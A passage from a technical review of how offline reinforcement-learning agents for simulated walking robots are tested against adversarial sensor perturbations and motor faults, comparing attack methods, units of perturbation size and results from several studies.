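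3. As a share of the maximum, this standard deviation is 1/√(3d), which is 0.140 in 17 dimensions and 0.174 in 11.
4. The sum is close to normally distributed, and the largest of 50 normal draws lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.
5. The best of 50 draws therefore reaches 2.25 × 0.140 = 0.315 of the maximum in 17 dimensions, just under 32 per cent, and 2.25 × 0.174 = 0.39 in 11, or 39 per cent.

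Taking more draws improves the result only slowly, because in 17 dimensions only about one draw in 9,000 reaches half the maximum. But equal weights are the hardest case for random sampling. If only one sensor had any effect, the best of 50 draws would reach 96 per cent of the maximum.

A gradient search does much better in this model, because the gradient gives the direction in which to move every reading at once. Yang and colleagues call their gradient version "mixed-order". It takes ten steps of size ε/10 and clips the result to the box. If each step moves every reading by the full ε/10, the search reaches 75 per cent of the maximum from an average starting point and about 90 per cent from the best of the 20 starting points. Nguyen and colleagues take five steps of 0.01 in a box of size 0.05, which is just enough to get from the true state to a corner.

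| Study | Search at each step | Share of the maximum, 17 dimensions | Share of the maximum, 11 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Xu | best of 20 random readings | 26% | 33% |
| Yang and colleagues, sampling; Xu and colleagues | best of 50 random readings | 32% | 39% |
| Yang and colleagues, mixed-order | 20 starts, 10 steps of ε/10 | about 90% | about 90% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 steps of ε/5 | 100% from the true state, 75% from a random start | the same |

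These percentages describe a linear objective, and neural networks are only roughly linear even in a small box. A gradient search can get stuck at a local maximum, so it helps to try several starting points. In the action-difference attack, a search that starts at the true state also gets stuck, because the difference there is zero, its minimum, and so the gradient is zero too. Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoid this by adding random noise to the gradient steps.

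The D4RL results agree with the model. The mixed-order search lowered the scores of both RORL and EDAC more than sampling did, on all three robots and for both attacks. On Walker2d, switching from sampling to gradients nearly halved EDAC's robust score under the action-difference attack. The difference was greater when Yang and colleagues gave larger perturbations more weight in the average. EDAC then scored 52.9 with sampling and 18.7 with gradients.

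The choice of search also changes how robust RORL appears. Under the sampled action-difference attack on Walker2d, RORL keeps 97 per cent of the score it gets under uniform noise, but it keeps only 60 per cent under the mixed-order version. RORL beats EDAC by a similar margin in both tests, so here the weak search distorted the estimate of damage more than the ranking.

One easy check is to enlarge the search until the score stops falling. Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with their most robust Atari agents and found that going from 10 gradient steps to 50 did not lower the scores further. This result makes it less likely that the search missed a stronger attack, though a longer search of the same kind can miss the same weakness.

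### Whose networks the attacker uses

Yang and colleagues use white-box attacks, which compute false readings for each tested agent from its own policy and critics. When an agent has several critics, the minimum-Q attack uses their average.

Xu and colleagues instead test their Robust Decision Transformer, an agent designed for corrupted training data, with a transfer attack. They train one IQL policy in advance, draw 50 readings at each step and pick the one that changes the IQL policy's action most. They then give that reading to the agent they are testing, at perturbation sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The Robust Decision Transformer stays stable even at 0.5, while the ordinary Decision Transformer and RIQL, a corruption-resistant version of IQL, lose much of their performance.

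A transfer attack can overstate the robustness of an agent that reacts to different sensors than the policy used to compute the attack. Suppose that the IQL policy responds mainly to the torso angle and the tested policy mainly to the knee's velocity. The reading that most affects the IQL policy has a large error in the torso angle, but its error in the knee velocity is roughly random. In the linear model, how well the attack transfers depends on the correlation between the effects that random errors have on the two policies. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen reading affects the tested policy on average half as much as the best of 50 draws chosen for that policy, or about 16 per cent of the maximum in 17 dimensions. With no correlation, the attack is no more effective than random noise.

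The Robust Decision Transformer also bases each action on the last 20 steps, while the IQL policy uses only the current observation. An attacker who designs perturbations against IQL therefore cannot exploit the errors already introduced into that history. The stability at 0.5 is good evidence that the agent tolerates noise and attacks designed for another policy, but weaker evidence about its own worst case. Transfer attacks are still useful in practice because they work on agents without a critic and represent an attacker who cannot inspect the agent.

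White-box attacks also vary in strength from agent to agent. RORL's smooth critics may guide a minimum-Q attacker better than EDAC's do. Yang and colleagues tested this by exchanging the critics. With each agent's own critics, RORL led EDAC by 37.3 points on Walker2d under the largest minimum-Q attack. When the attacker used the same critics against both agents, the lead grew to 51.2 points. EDAC's own critics had apparently guided the attacker poorly, which made EDAC look more robust than it was.

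### Attacks that allow for the defence

Some defences change the observation before it reaches the policy. An attacker who ignores this step will look for observations that mislead the undefended policy, and the defence may remove their effect. The resulting score measures how well the defence handles an attacker who is unaware of it. To estimate the worst case, the attacker must choose the observation that does the most harm after the defence has processed it.

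DMBP, Yang and Xu's denoiser, passes this test in part. Their attacker takes account of the defence by running candidate readings through the denoiser and selecting by the cleaned result, but it chooses from only 20 random candidates, which achieves about 26 per cent of the maximum in the linear model with 17 dimensions. A gradient search through the denoiser would be a harder test, but a computationally demanding one, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of each reading through every denoising step. DMBP also uses its earlier estimates to produce later ones, so an attacker could introduce a small error that distorts the estimates several steps later. A search over the current reading alone would not reveal this. Other researchers could build such tests from the published code, which has separate evaluation scripts for the agent with and without the denoiser, each with a choice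 of attack.

Randomness causes a related problem. A stochastic policy can return different actions for the same reading, and a diffusion model starts from random noise each time. An attacker who tries each candidate once may select a reading because of an unlucky draw, and the policy may then draw a harmless action when it acts on that reading. The attacker should compare average harm over many draws:

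choose the ŝ in B(s, ε) that minimises the average of Q(s, a) over actions a drawn from π(ŝ)

Without this averaging, a random policy can appear robust only because the attacker's comparisons are noisy. DMBP can too, because some randomness remains even after it averages 50 denoised estimates.

### Attackers that plan ahead

All the attacks so far choose each false reading for its effect on the current action. Even with an unlimited search and a perfect critic, this greedy approach can miss the worst case. The critic estimates the future reward if the agent takes one bad action and then continues with correct readings. The attacker, however, will interfere again at the next step:

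- greedy attack: minimise the expected r + γV(s′), where V assumes no further attack
- worst case: minimise the expected r + γV*(s′), where V* assumes that the attack continues in the worst possible way

Suppose a Hopper has 500 steps left. One false reading would reduce its future reward by 10 points, and another by only 2, because the robot would lean slightly and then recover. A greedy attacker chooses the first because it considers each false reading alone. But if a further false reading could topple the robot while it leans, choosing the lean would remove the reward from almost all the remaining steps. The robust critic attack has the same limitation, because the attacker trains that critic on how the agent acts on correct readings.

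Zhang and colleagues (2021) let the attacker learn to plan. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with the agent as part of the environment. Training repeats these steps:

1. The attacker observes the true state s and proposes a shift Δ.
2. The software clips s + Δ to the ball and passes the result to the agent.
3. The agent acts, and the simulator returns a reward r and the next state.
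4. The attacker receives −r as its own reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, a standard algorithm updates the attacker. Zhang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

This attacker needs to run the agent many times in the simulator, but it doesn't need the agent's gradients. The table gives the average raw returns of agents that Zhang and colleagues also trained online with PPO. The Ant is a four-legged robot.

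| Robot | ε | No attack | Action-difference | Robust critic | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, the robust critic attack nearly stops the robot, while the learned attacker makes it run backwards. The learned attacker improves less on the robust critic attack on Hopper and Walker2d, perhaps because those robots fall easily and a fall ends the episode before much negative reward can build up.

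Zhang and colleagues also attacked agents trained with a smoothness penalty on the policy, similar to RORL's. On Walker2d, such an agent's return was 3808 under the robust critic attack and 2908 under the learned attack. On Ant, the returns were 3412 and 2511. Both returns were about a quarter lower under the learned attack. RORL's scores under the mixed-order attack could also be too optimistic, because a learned attack might lower them further. However, Zhang and colleagues tested online agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to offline ones.

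A small grid world shows that smoother networks alone would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent an exactly computed optimal policy, with no neural network, and let an attacker shift the agent's observed position by one square. The attacker repeatedly steered the agent into traps. A policy that remembered past observations almost eliminated the damage. Alternately training an agent and an attacker also helped on the robots, but it requires fresh interaction, which an offline agent does not have.

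Nguyen and colleagues describe a second learned attacker, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), as a white-box counterpart to the first. Neither attacker appears in the D4RL tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Yang and Xu, or Xu and colleagues. Using one would not break the rules of offline learning, because the agent finishes training before the attacker starts. But a learned attacker only approximates the optimal attack, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks, and the agent's score under such an attack is still an upper bound on its worst-case score.

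### What a guarantee would require

A certified lower bound is a proof that no attack within the ball can push the score below a stated value. The worst-case score would lie between this bound and an attacked score. The total-variation bound introduced earlier has this form, but at the usual discount factor of 0.99 it is informative only if the total variation distance is below about 0.01.

More generally, the distance must be below this threshold:

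threshold = (1 − γ) / [(1 − γ)² + γ]

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.11. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10R, a tenth of the highest possible value, would require a distance of about 0.0005, where R is the largest possible reward. The bound is this strict because it has to allow for tasks in which one wrong action ruins everything afterwards. At γ = 0.99, about 100 future steps matter, and a 1 per cent chance of a different action at each step adds up to roughly one wrong action over that period.

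For a robot, these distances correspond to tiny changes in torque. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a small distance d apart have a total variation distance of about 0.4d/σ. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a constant twice as large, which would halve the figures that follow. With σ = 0.1, on a torque scale from −1 to 1, the bound is informative only if no reading in the ball can change the mean action by more than 0.0025. Guaranteeing a 10R limit would require keeping that change below about 0.00013. For a deterministic policy such as TD3+BC, any change in the action makes the distance 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the actions, but the guarantee then applies to the noisy policy.

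Other methods certify the action itself. A convex relaxation bounds each nonlinear function in a neural network above and below with straight lines, then uses these bounds to compute a range that contains the output for every input in the ball. In a video game with a few discrete actions, this can prove that the chosen action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions for which the proof succeeds. One of their Pong agents kept the maximum score of 21 under a ten-step attack, but the proof succeeded for none of its actions, so its true worst-case score could be anything up to 21.

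On a walking robot, almost any false reading changes the torques a little. A certificate can bound that change, but guaranteeing a score also requires a bound on how the robot's movement diverges over up to 1000 steps. Research on such bounds continues with *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which uses the same state-adversarial model. It defines the robustness gap as the difference between a state's normal value and its value under the best adversary, and again uses the policy's largest total variation distance within the ball.

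Yang and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, Yang and Xu, and Xu and colleagues all report D4RL scores under false observations, but none of these scores is a certified lower bound. The theorems in the RORL paper concern how far the learned policy falls short of the best one in a simplified linear problem, not these scores. Xu and colleagues cite COPA (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which certifies offline reinforcement-learning policies against poisoned training data but not against false sensor readings at test time.

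## What does an observation perturbation of size 0.1 mean?

Every attack and bound discussed so far depends on ε, but an ε of 0.1 can mean very different disturbances to the robot in two papers. To interpret the number, we also need to know the units of the observation, the shape of the noise and, for a deliberate attack, the norm that defines the ball.

### Raw and normalised readings

The simulator returns raw readings in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Many algorithms normalise each reading before it reaches the policy:

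zᵢ = (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of reading i in the dataset. If ε applies to raw readings, each can move by ε in its physical units, which is ε/σᵢ standard deviations. If ε applies to normalised readings, each can move by εσᵢ in its physical units.

The next table shows this calculation for the Hopper medium dataset. The standard deviations come from Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper*, which uses them to rescale its inputs. Hugging Face does not name the dataset version, so the values for hopper-medium-v2 may differ slightly.

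| Reading | Standard deviation | Raw 0.1, in standard deviations | Normalised 0.1, in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 0.178 m | 0.56 | 0.018 m |
| Torso angle | 0.054 rad | 1.84 | 0.005 rad |
| Thigh joint angle | 0.213 rad | 0.47 | 0.021 rad |
| Knee angle | 0.145 rad | 0.69 | 0.015 rad |
| Foot joint angle | 0.612 rad | 0.16 | 0.061 rad |
| Forward speed | 0.852 m/s | 0.12 | 0.085 m/s |
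| Vertical speed | 1.452 m/s | 0.07 | 0.145 m/s |
| Torso angular velocity | 0.675 rad/s | 0.15 | 0.068 rad/s |
| Thigh joint velocity | 1.536 rad/s | 0.07 | 0.154 rad/s |
| Knee velocity | 1.616 rad/s | 0.06 | 0.162 rad/s |
| Foot joint velocity | 5.607 rad/s | 0.02 | 0.561 rad/s |

A raw perturbation of 0.1 shifts the torso angle by nearly two standard deviations and the foot's joint velocity by about 0.02 standard deviations. For the torso, 0.1 radians is 5.7 degrees, half the tilt at which an episode ends in the Farama Foundation's Hopper. A normalised perturbation of 0.1 shifts the same angle by 0.3 degrees.

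A normalised 0.1 allows smaller errors than a raw 0.1 in seven readings and larger errors in four, so neither convention is simply the harder test. Even a normalised 0.3, the largest size in the RORL study, allows an error of only 0.016 radians in the torso angle, less than a sixth of what a raw 0.1 allows. In the foot's joint velocity, it allows an error of 1.7 radians per second, 17 times as much as a raw 0.1.

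Yang and colleagues normalise so that the attacker has the same budget for every reading, but the physical disturbance then depends on the training data. The thigh angle has a standard deviation of 0.143 radians in the expert data, according to Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper*. In the medium-replay data it is 0.344 radians, according to Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium-replay trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper*. The same normalised ε therefore produces a thigh-angle error 2.4 times as large for an agent trained on medium-replay data as for one trained on expert data, although the robot is the same.

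Raw units avoid this problem but make robots hard to compare. Walker2d's torso angle has a standard deviation of 0.356 radians in Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium-replay trajectories sampled from the Gym Walker2d*, much larger than the Hopper's. A raw perturbation of 0.1 is therefore 0.28 standard deviations on Walker2d and 1.57 on the Hopper. This may partly explain why TD3+BC kept 48 per cent of its score on Walker2d but only 18 per cent on the Hopper in Yang and Xu's tests, which used medium-replay data and Gaussian noise of 0.10.

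### Which units the studies use

| Study | Sizes tested | Units | Random noise | Ball for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 to 0.3 | normalised | uniform | l-infinity |
| Yang and Xu | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | raw | Gaussian and uniform | l-infinity |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.05 | not stated | Gaussian | norm not stated |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | not stated | drawn from the ball | l-infinity |

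The disagreement goes back to research on online agents. Yang and Xu list Zhang and colleagues (2020) among those who perturb normalised observations. They perturb raw observations themselves, and cite two other studies of online agents as precedents.

Units matter most when one table compares algorithms that normalise their inputs with algorithms that do not. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by normalising the observations for all three agents in their main comparison. Yang and Xu compare both kinds of algorithm, since TD3+BC and RORL normalise while BCQ and CQL in their original form do not. But they add the noise to the raw observation, before any rescaling, so all their agents face the same physical error.

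The units of ε are less certain in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. They trained TD3+BC, CQL and BCQ as the original papers prescribe, which implies that only TD3+BC received normalised inputs. If their software perturbs the policy's input directly, ε = 0.05 was in normalised units for TD3+BC and in raw units for the other two. That difference could partly explain TD3+BC's unusually small loss under the action-difference attack on Walker2d.

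Nguyen and colleagues' Hopper results suggest that TD3+BC received normalised noise. With expert data, Gaussian noise of 0.05 lowered their agent's score by half a point, while raw noise of 0.05 lowered the score of Yang and Xu's agent by 77 points. For the torso angle, a raw 0.05 is 1.1 standard deviations in the expert data, 22 times as large as a normalised 0.05. The results for CQL and BCQ don't indicate which kind of noise those agents received, because Nguyen and colleagues tested them only on Walker2d, where raw noise does less damage.

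Xu and colleagues probably express perturbation size in normalised units. They normalise states during training and scale their corruption of the training data by each state variable's standard deviation. Their agent also remained stable at a perturbation size of 0.5, which in raw units would be an error in the Hopper's torso angle two and a half times the angle at which the episode ends.

### The shape of the noise

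Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of ε, compared with 0.58ε for uniform noise, and its size has no upper limit. Over a 1000-step episode, the largest Gaussian error in any one state dimension is typically about 3.4ε. With a raw ε of 0.1, the Hopper's torso angle would be wrong by about 19 degrees at some point.

Yang and Xu's results on Walker2d with medium-replay data show how much this matters. They tested Gaussian noise at 0.10 and 0.15 and uniform noise at 0.15, which has a standard deviation of 0.087.

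| Algorithm | Gaussian, 0.15 | Uniform, 0.15 | Gaussian, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 11.2 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| CQL | 48.6 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| TD3+BC | 16.5 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 19.2 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| RORL | 89.4 | 89.9 | 88.6 |

At the same nominal size of 0.15, TD3+BC scores three times as high under uniform noise as under Gaussian noise. The uniform results are much closer to the Gaussian results at 0.10, where the standard deviations nearly match. Standard deviation is therefore a better basis than ε for comparing random noise. Uniform noise would need a limit of 0.173 to have the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise of 0.10.

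### The norm

An l-2 ball limits the straight-line distance from the true state instead of each reading separately:

√[(ŝ₁ − s₁)² + … + (ŝ_d − s_d)²] ≤ ε

The l-infinity box and the l-2 ball of radius ε differ more as the number of readings d grows, because the box's corners lie √d × ε from its centre. This distance is 1.4ε in two dimensions and 4.1ε for Walker2d's 17 readings. The ball fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions, about a thousandth in 11 and about a millionth in 17.

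How much this weakens an attack depends on the policy. If all readings matter equally and their effects add up, the worst point in the box does √d times as much harm as the worst point in the l-2 ball. If only one reading matters, the two are equally harmful. So no single factor converts an l-2 result into an l-infinity result. In raw units, the l-2 distance also adds squared metres to squared radians, so its value changes if height is in centimetres rather than metres.

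Nguyen and colleagues refer only to an "ε-ball". If they meant an l-2 ball, their attacks on Walker2d may have been as little as a quarter as strong as attacks within the usual box. Their Gaussian noise has no such limit. In Walker2d's 17 dimensions, it typically puts the observation about 4.1ε from the true state, as far away as a corner of the box. Since this noise did so little harm on Walker2d, the direction of an error must matter far more there than its length.

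### Choosing the sizes

Basing ε on the error of a real sensor gives it a practical meaning, but each reading then needs its own limit, and the D4RL walkers have no physical sensors to copy. Suppose a Hopper had accurate clocks and joint encoders, and estimated each joint's velocity from two successive angles 0.008 seconds apart. If each angle could be wrong by e, the velocity could be wrong by 2e/0.008, or 250e. In raw units, angles and velocities have the same limit. In units normalised on the medium dataset, the limit for joint velocities is 7 to 11 times that for the matching angles. Both ratios are far below 250, although filtering would reduce a real robot's velocity errors.

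Testing a range of perturbation sizes avoids having to justify a single choice and shows where performance breaks down. Yang and colleagues tested CQL on Walker2d at 100 sizes between 0 and 0.15. A single size can easily be uninformative. With raw Gaussian noise of 0.10 on HalfCheetah with expert data, all five of Yang and Xu's undefended algorithms scored below 8, so the test was of little use for ranking them. At 0.15 on Walker2d with medium-replay data, RORL's score did not drop.

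Researchers still have to choose where a sweep ends, and this choice affects any average over it. Sweeps also take a lot of computation. The mixed-order attack in the RORL study needs eight million gradient steps per agent at each perturbation size for ten full episodes and four seeds.

A third approach is to base the test size on the size used in training. Testing at the training size checks whether a defence does what its designers intended, and testing at larger sizes shows whether the protection extends further. Yang and colleagues smoothed the policy with perturbations of up to 0.05 on HalfCheetah, 0.07 on Walker2d and 0.01 on Hopper. Their largest test size, 0.3, was 6, about 4 and 30 times the respective training sizes. The weakness of this approach is that the test size depends on the defence, and a size that suits one method may be irrelevant to another.

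The comparison also fails if the units differ. If Yang and Xu trained RORL at its published size of 0.005 for expert data, their raw test perturbation of 0.05 on the Hopper was 224 times the training size for the torso angle but only 1.7 times for the foot's joint velocity.

### Readings that could not occur

All these tests can produce observations that no working robot would generate. In the expert data, the Hopper's average torso angle is −0.112 radians. At that angle, raw Gaussian noise of 0.10 gives a reading beyond the limit of ±0.2 about 19 per cent of the time. The policy then observes a robot that has already fallen, even though the episode continues. Uniform noise of the same nominal size does this 6 per cent of the time, and a normalised perturbation of 0.1 never does.

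Other false readings are each possible on their own but contradict each other. With fresh uniform noise of 0.1 at each step, two successive foot angles can differ by an extra 0.2 radians in 0.008 seconds, which implies an extra 25 radians per second, while the reported velocity is wrong by at most 0.1. A defence with a memory can compare the two angles, unlike a policy that uses only the current observation. Independent noise may therefore favour a denoiser such as DMBP, which performed much worse against the lasting offsets in the FORL experiments.

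Impossible readings may be worth keeping in the test, because a broken sensor or an intruder could produce them, and an agent that withstands every reading in the box also withstands the plausible ones. But an agent may score low only because of readings that ordinary sensor error would never produce. To test for ordinary error, researchers could perturb the robot's simulated pose and motion and then calculate all the readings from that false state, which would keep angles and velocities consistent over time.

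## How are motor commands perturbed, and are offline agents more fragile than online ones?

The main test of faulty motors on D4RL multiplies each joint's torque by a factor that stays fixed for a whole episode. When a search picks the most harmful factors, offline agents trained on expert data lose nearly all of their return. On HalfCheetah and Ant, these expert-trained agents lose far more than online agents, but offline agents trained on medium data don't.

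### A fault that lasts the whole episode

Ayabe and colleagues published this protocol in December 2024 and revised it in 2025. Each motor delivers 1 + δᵢ times the torque the policy commands, with a separate δᵢ between −ε and ε for each joint i.

A fault is a list with one number per motor, so it has three numbers on Hopper, six on HalfCheetah and eight on Ant. On Hopper and HalfCheetah ε is 0.3, so a motor delivers between 70 and 130 per cent of the torque the policy commands. On Ant ε is 0.5. Because ε is a proportion, it avoids the confusion over units that complicates observation tests. The same ε can still disturb two policies differently. A policy that uses small torques receives small errors, and MuJoCo caps each torque at the motor's limit, so a fault cannot strengthen a command already at full power.

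The fault model comes from Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, who tested agents trained online. They had in mind modelling errors and physical failures, which stay nearly constant over time. Real faults are more varied. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) names locked joints and partial or complete loss of power as the faults researchers mostly address. The formula cannot represent a locked joint, which does not move whatever the torque, and a dead motor would need δ = −1. Motors also wear out gradually. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lists reduced torque, slower response and intermittent effectiveness, of which a constant multiplier captures only the first.

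In other tests the error can change during the episode. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) proposed a probabilistic version, in which an adversary takes control with probability at most ρ and performs the worst possible action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also uses this version. If ρ is 0.1, the adversary controls up to about 100 of 1000 steps, and the motors work perfectly in the rest. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds random actuator noise to the actions of agents trained offline. An agent could pass this noise test and still fall over with one motor permanently 30 per cent too strong, because a constant error, like a lasting sensor offset, doesn't cancel out over time.

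### Searching for the worst fault

In the random condition, Ayabe and colleagues draw a new fault at the start of each test episode, with every δᵢ equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. In the adversarial condition they use differential evolution, an optimisation method that improves a population of candidates by recombining them. It needs only the returns, not the agent's networks. With the settings of Otomo and colleagues, the search works as follows:

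1. Draw a population of random faults. Ayabe and colleagues use 45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant, which is 15 per joint.
2. For each fault in the population, build a mutant. Start from the most harmful fault so far and add the difference between two randomly chosen faults, multiplied by a random number F between 0.5 and 1.
3. Build a trial fault by taking each joint's value from the mutant with probability 0.7 and from the existing fault otherwise. At least one value must come from the mutant.
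4. Clip every value to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Run 100 episodes with the trial fault and 100 with the existing one, and keep whichever gives the lower average return.
6. Repeat from step 2. Ayabe and colleagues run 30 generations.

Suppose the most harmful Hopper fault so far is (0.30, −0.20, 0.10) for the thigh, knee and foot joints, and two random faults differ by (0.20, 0.20, −0.40). With F = 0.8, the mutant is (0.46, −0.04, −0.22). If the trial keeps the existing fault's knee value of 0.12 and clipping lowers the thigh value to 0.30, the result is (0.30, 0.12, −0.22), which makes the thigh and knee motors too strong and the foot motor too weak. The mutation steps are large at first because the faults are diverse, and they shrink as the faults become more alike.

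Unlike the observation attacks, this search judges each fault by the return of whole episodes, so it doesn't rely on a critic or favour immediate damage over delayed damage. It also has to find only three to eight numbers per agent, rather than a new false reading at every step. However, it needs a lot of computation. Thirty generations on Ant produce 3,600 trial faults, and at 200 episodes per comparison the search would take 720,000 episodes, which is practical only in a simulator.

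Otomo and colleagues gave differential evolution, random search and a numerical gradient method the same computing time, 1,250 minutes on Ant. Differential evolution found the most harmful fault and converged fastest. At ε = 0.5, the faults it found for an Ant trained with PPO mostly hit the hip and ankle of the leg that did most of the walking. The extra torque pushed the robot upwards, and it tended to fall. A humanoid robot with 17 joints lost almost no performance at any perturbation size up to 0.5, and the search did no better there than random sampling. One explanation Otomo and colleagues offer is that the humanoid had fallen so often in training that it had learned to avoid falling.

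### Results with expert data

Ayabe and colleagues trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL's expert data, and PPO, SAC and TD3 online. They tested every agent for 1,000 episodes per condition. Each cell gives the average raw return with healthy motors, with random faults and with adversarial faults.

| Agent | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline) | 2371 / 1556 / 282 | 11414 / 8036 / 244 | 4511 / 3102 / −1129 |
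| TD3+BC (offline) | 3597 / 2027 / 424 | 11713 / 9034 / 1227 | 4715 / 3317 / −1209 |
| IQL (offline) | 1631 / 1290 / 421 | 9316 / 6198 / 313 | 4175 / 2851 / −1503 |
| PPO (online) | 2529 / 1456 / 346 | 6822 / 6579 / 5985 | 5698 / 4975 / 2654 |
| SAC (online) | 3148 / 1945 / 445 | 7664 / 5610 / 2841 | 6070 / 4226 / 942 |
| TD3 (online) | 3439 / 2706 / 487 | 7076 / 5801 / 3713 | 5154 / 3349 / 685 |

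On D4RL's normalized scale, TD3+BC on Hopper scores 111.1 without motor faults, 62.9 with random faults and 13.7 with adversarial ones. The adversarial score corresponds to a raw return of about 424. Without faults, the agent earns about 3.6 points per step and would reach that return in 118 steps, so under adversarial faults the robot probably falls within about a second.

Many random faults seem to do little harm while others topple the robot, so the average return represents neither outcome well. TD3+BC's Hopper returns under these faults have a mean of 2027 and a standard deviation of 1394. If about half the episodes ended in an early fall with a return of 424 and the rest ran normally with a return of 3597, the standard deviation would be about 1590, not far from the observed value.

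Some of the loss behind the negative Ant returns may come from a torque penalty and not from worse walking. Ant's reward deducts half the sum of the squared torques, and the study computes this penalty from the altered torques. If all eight torques were 0.5, strengthening each by half would raise the penalty from 1.0 to 2.25 per step, which would lower the return by 1,250 points over 1,000 steps even if the robot walked exactly as before.

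The study's pseudocode, even in the current version, applies the fault when it computes the reward but draws the next state from the original action. Code that followed it literally would leave the robot's movement unchanged and affect only the torque penalty. On Hopper, that penalty could change by only about two points per episode, which cannot explain a drop from 3597 to 424. The software must have sent the altered torques to the simulator, and a later study by three of the same researchers defines the next state using the altered action.

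### Are offline agents more fragile?

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline agents are significantly more vulnerable than online ones, and they attribute this mainly to the offline setting itself. With expert data, the gap is very large on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper it is very small, with offline agents averaging 376 under adversarial faults and online agents 426. The comparison changes when it includes the other datasets they tested. Each row of the next table averages three algorithms and shows the return with healthy motors, the return under adversarial faults and the share of raw return retained.

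| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, expert data | 2533 → 376 (15%) | 10814 → 595 (6%) | 4467 → −1280 (below zero) |
| Offline, medium-expert data | 2289 → 462 (20%) | 9756 → 1817 (19%) | 4323 → 1459 (34%) |
| Offline, medium data | 1733 → 649 (37%) | 5536 → 3281 (59%) | 3980 → 1711 (43%) |
| Online | 3039 → 426 (14%) | 7187 → 4180 (58%) | 5641 → 1427 (25%) |

Offline agents trained on medium data keep as large a share of their return as online agents on HalfCheetah and a larger share on Hopper and Ant. On Hopper and Ant they also earn more in absolute terms, so their larger share is not just the result of a lower starting return. On HalfCheetah they earn less, 3281 against 4180. Under random faults they lose a smaller share than online agents on all three robots. The same three algorithms are therefore about as robust as online agents when trained on medium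 data, still without any online experience. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that offline agents trained on expert data are fragile on HalfCheetah and Ant.

Even that claim mixes the effect of offline learning with the effect of speed. Without perturbations, the expert-trained HalfCheetah agents earn 50 per cent more than the online ones, so they run much faster, and a fast gait may tolerate less error however the agent learned it. Attacking the online SAC agent that recorded the expert data would separate the two explanations, because that agent runs fast but learned by trial and error. The comparison also depends on the online algorithm. On HalfCheetah, PPO keeps 88 per cent of its return, while SAC and TD3 together keep 44 per cent, less than the offline agents trained on medium data.

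The fault sizes also put the expert-trained agents at a disadvantage, because Ayabe and colleagues chose them by observing how these agents' returns declined as ε grew. They used 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the loss levelled off, and 0.5 for Ant, where the return fell below zero. At ε = 0.3, the Ant agents still average 1689 under adversarial faults, 38 per cent of their normal return.

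One of the expert-trained agents, IQL, was also unusually weak. Its return of 1631 on Hopper is a normalized score of about 51, far below the published 109.4. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, the later study just mentioned, retrained IQL and reached 107.6. Under adversarial faults, the retrained agent scored 15.8, or about 494 in raw return. Using this agent instead lowers the offline share on Hopper from 15 to about 13 per cent, so offline and online agents remain almost level on that task.

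### Does broader data make agents robust?

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the better results with medium and medium-expert data to coverage, the variety of states and actions in the data. An expert repeats much the same motion, so an agent trained on its data learns from little else, while a weaker policy wobbles and recovers. To measure coverage, they grouped each robot's expert and medium data into 100 clusters of similar state-action pairs. The medium data spread more evenly over the clusters on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper the two datasets looked nearly identical, and robustness to adversarial faults improved least there.

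Coverage and speed usually change together, but TD3+BC's speed barely changes between expert and medium-expert data. On HalfCheetah, its normal return is 11713 with expert data and 11729 with medium-expert data, while its return under adversarial faults rises from 1227 to 2273. On Ant, the normal return falls slightly, from 4715 to 4588, while the return under adversarial faults rises from −1209 to 1837. Adding weaker data seems to have made these agents more robust without slowing them much, which is good evidence for the coverage explanation.

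However, coverage cannot be the whole explanation. The medium-expert dataset contains both the medium and the expert records, so it covers at least as much as the medium dataset. Yet agents trained on it earn less reward under adversarial faults than agents trained on the medium dataset alone, on all three robots. They learn to move more like the expert, and that gait is easier to disrupt.

A misprint obscures this on Hopper. The current version of the study lists the average medium-expert return under adversarial faults as 700, which would be higher than the 649 for medium data, but the three entries (453, 500 and 432) average 462. The medium-expert average under random faults is also wrong and should be 1359, not 1262.

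### Why altering the recorded actions did not help

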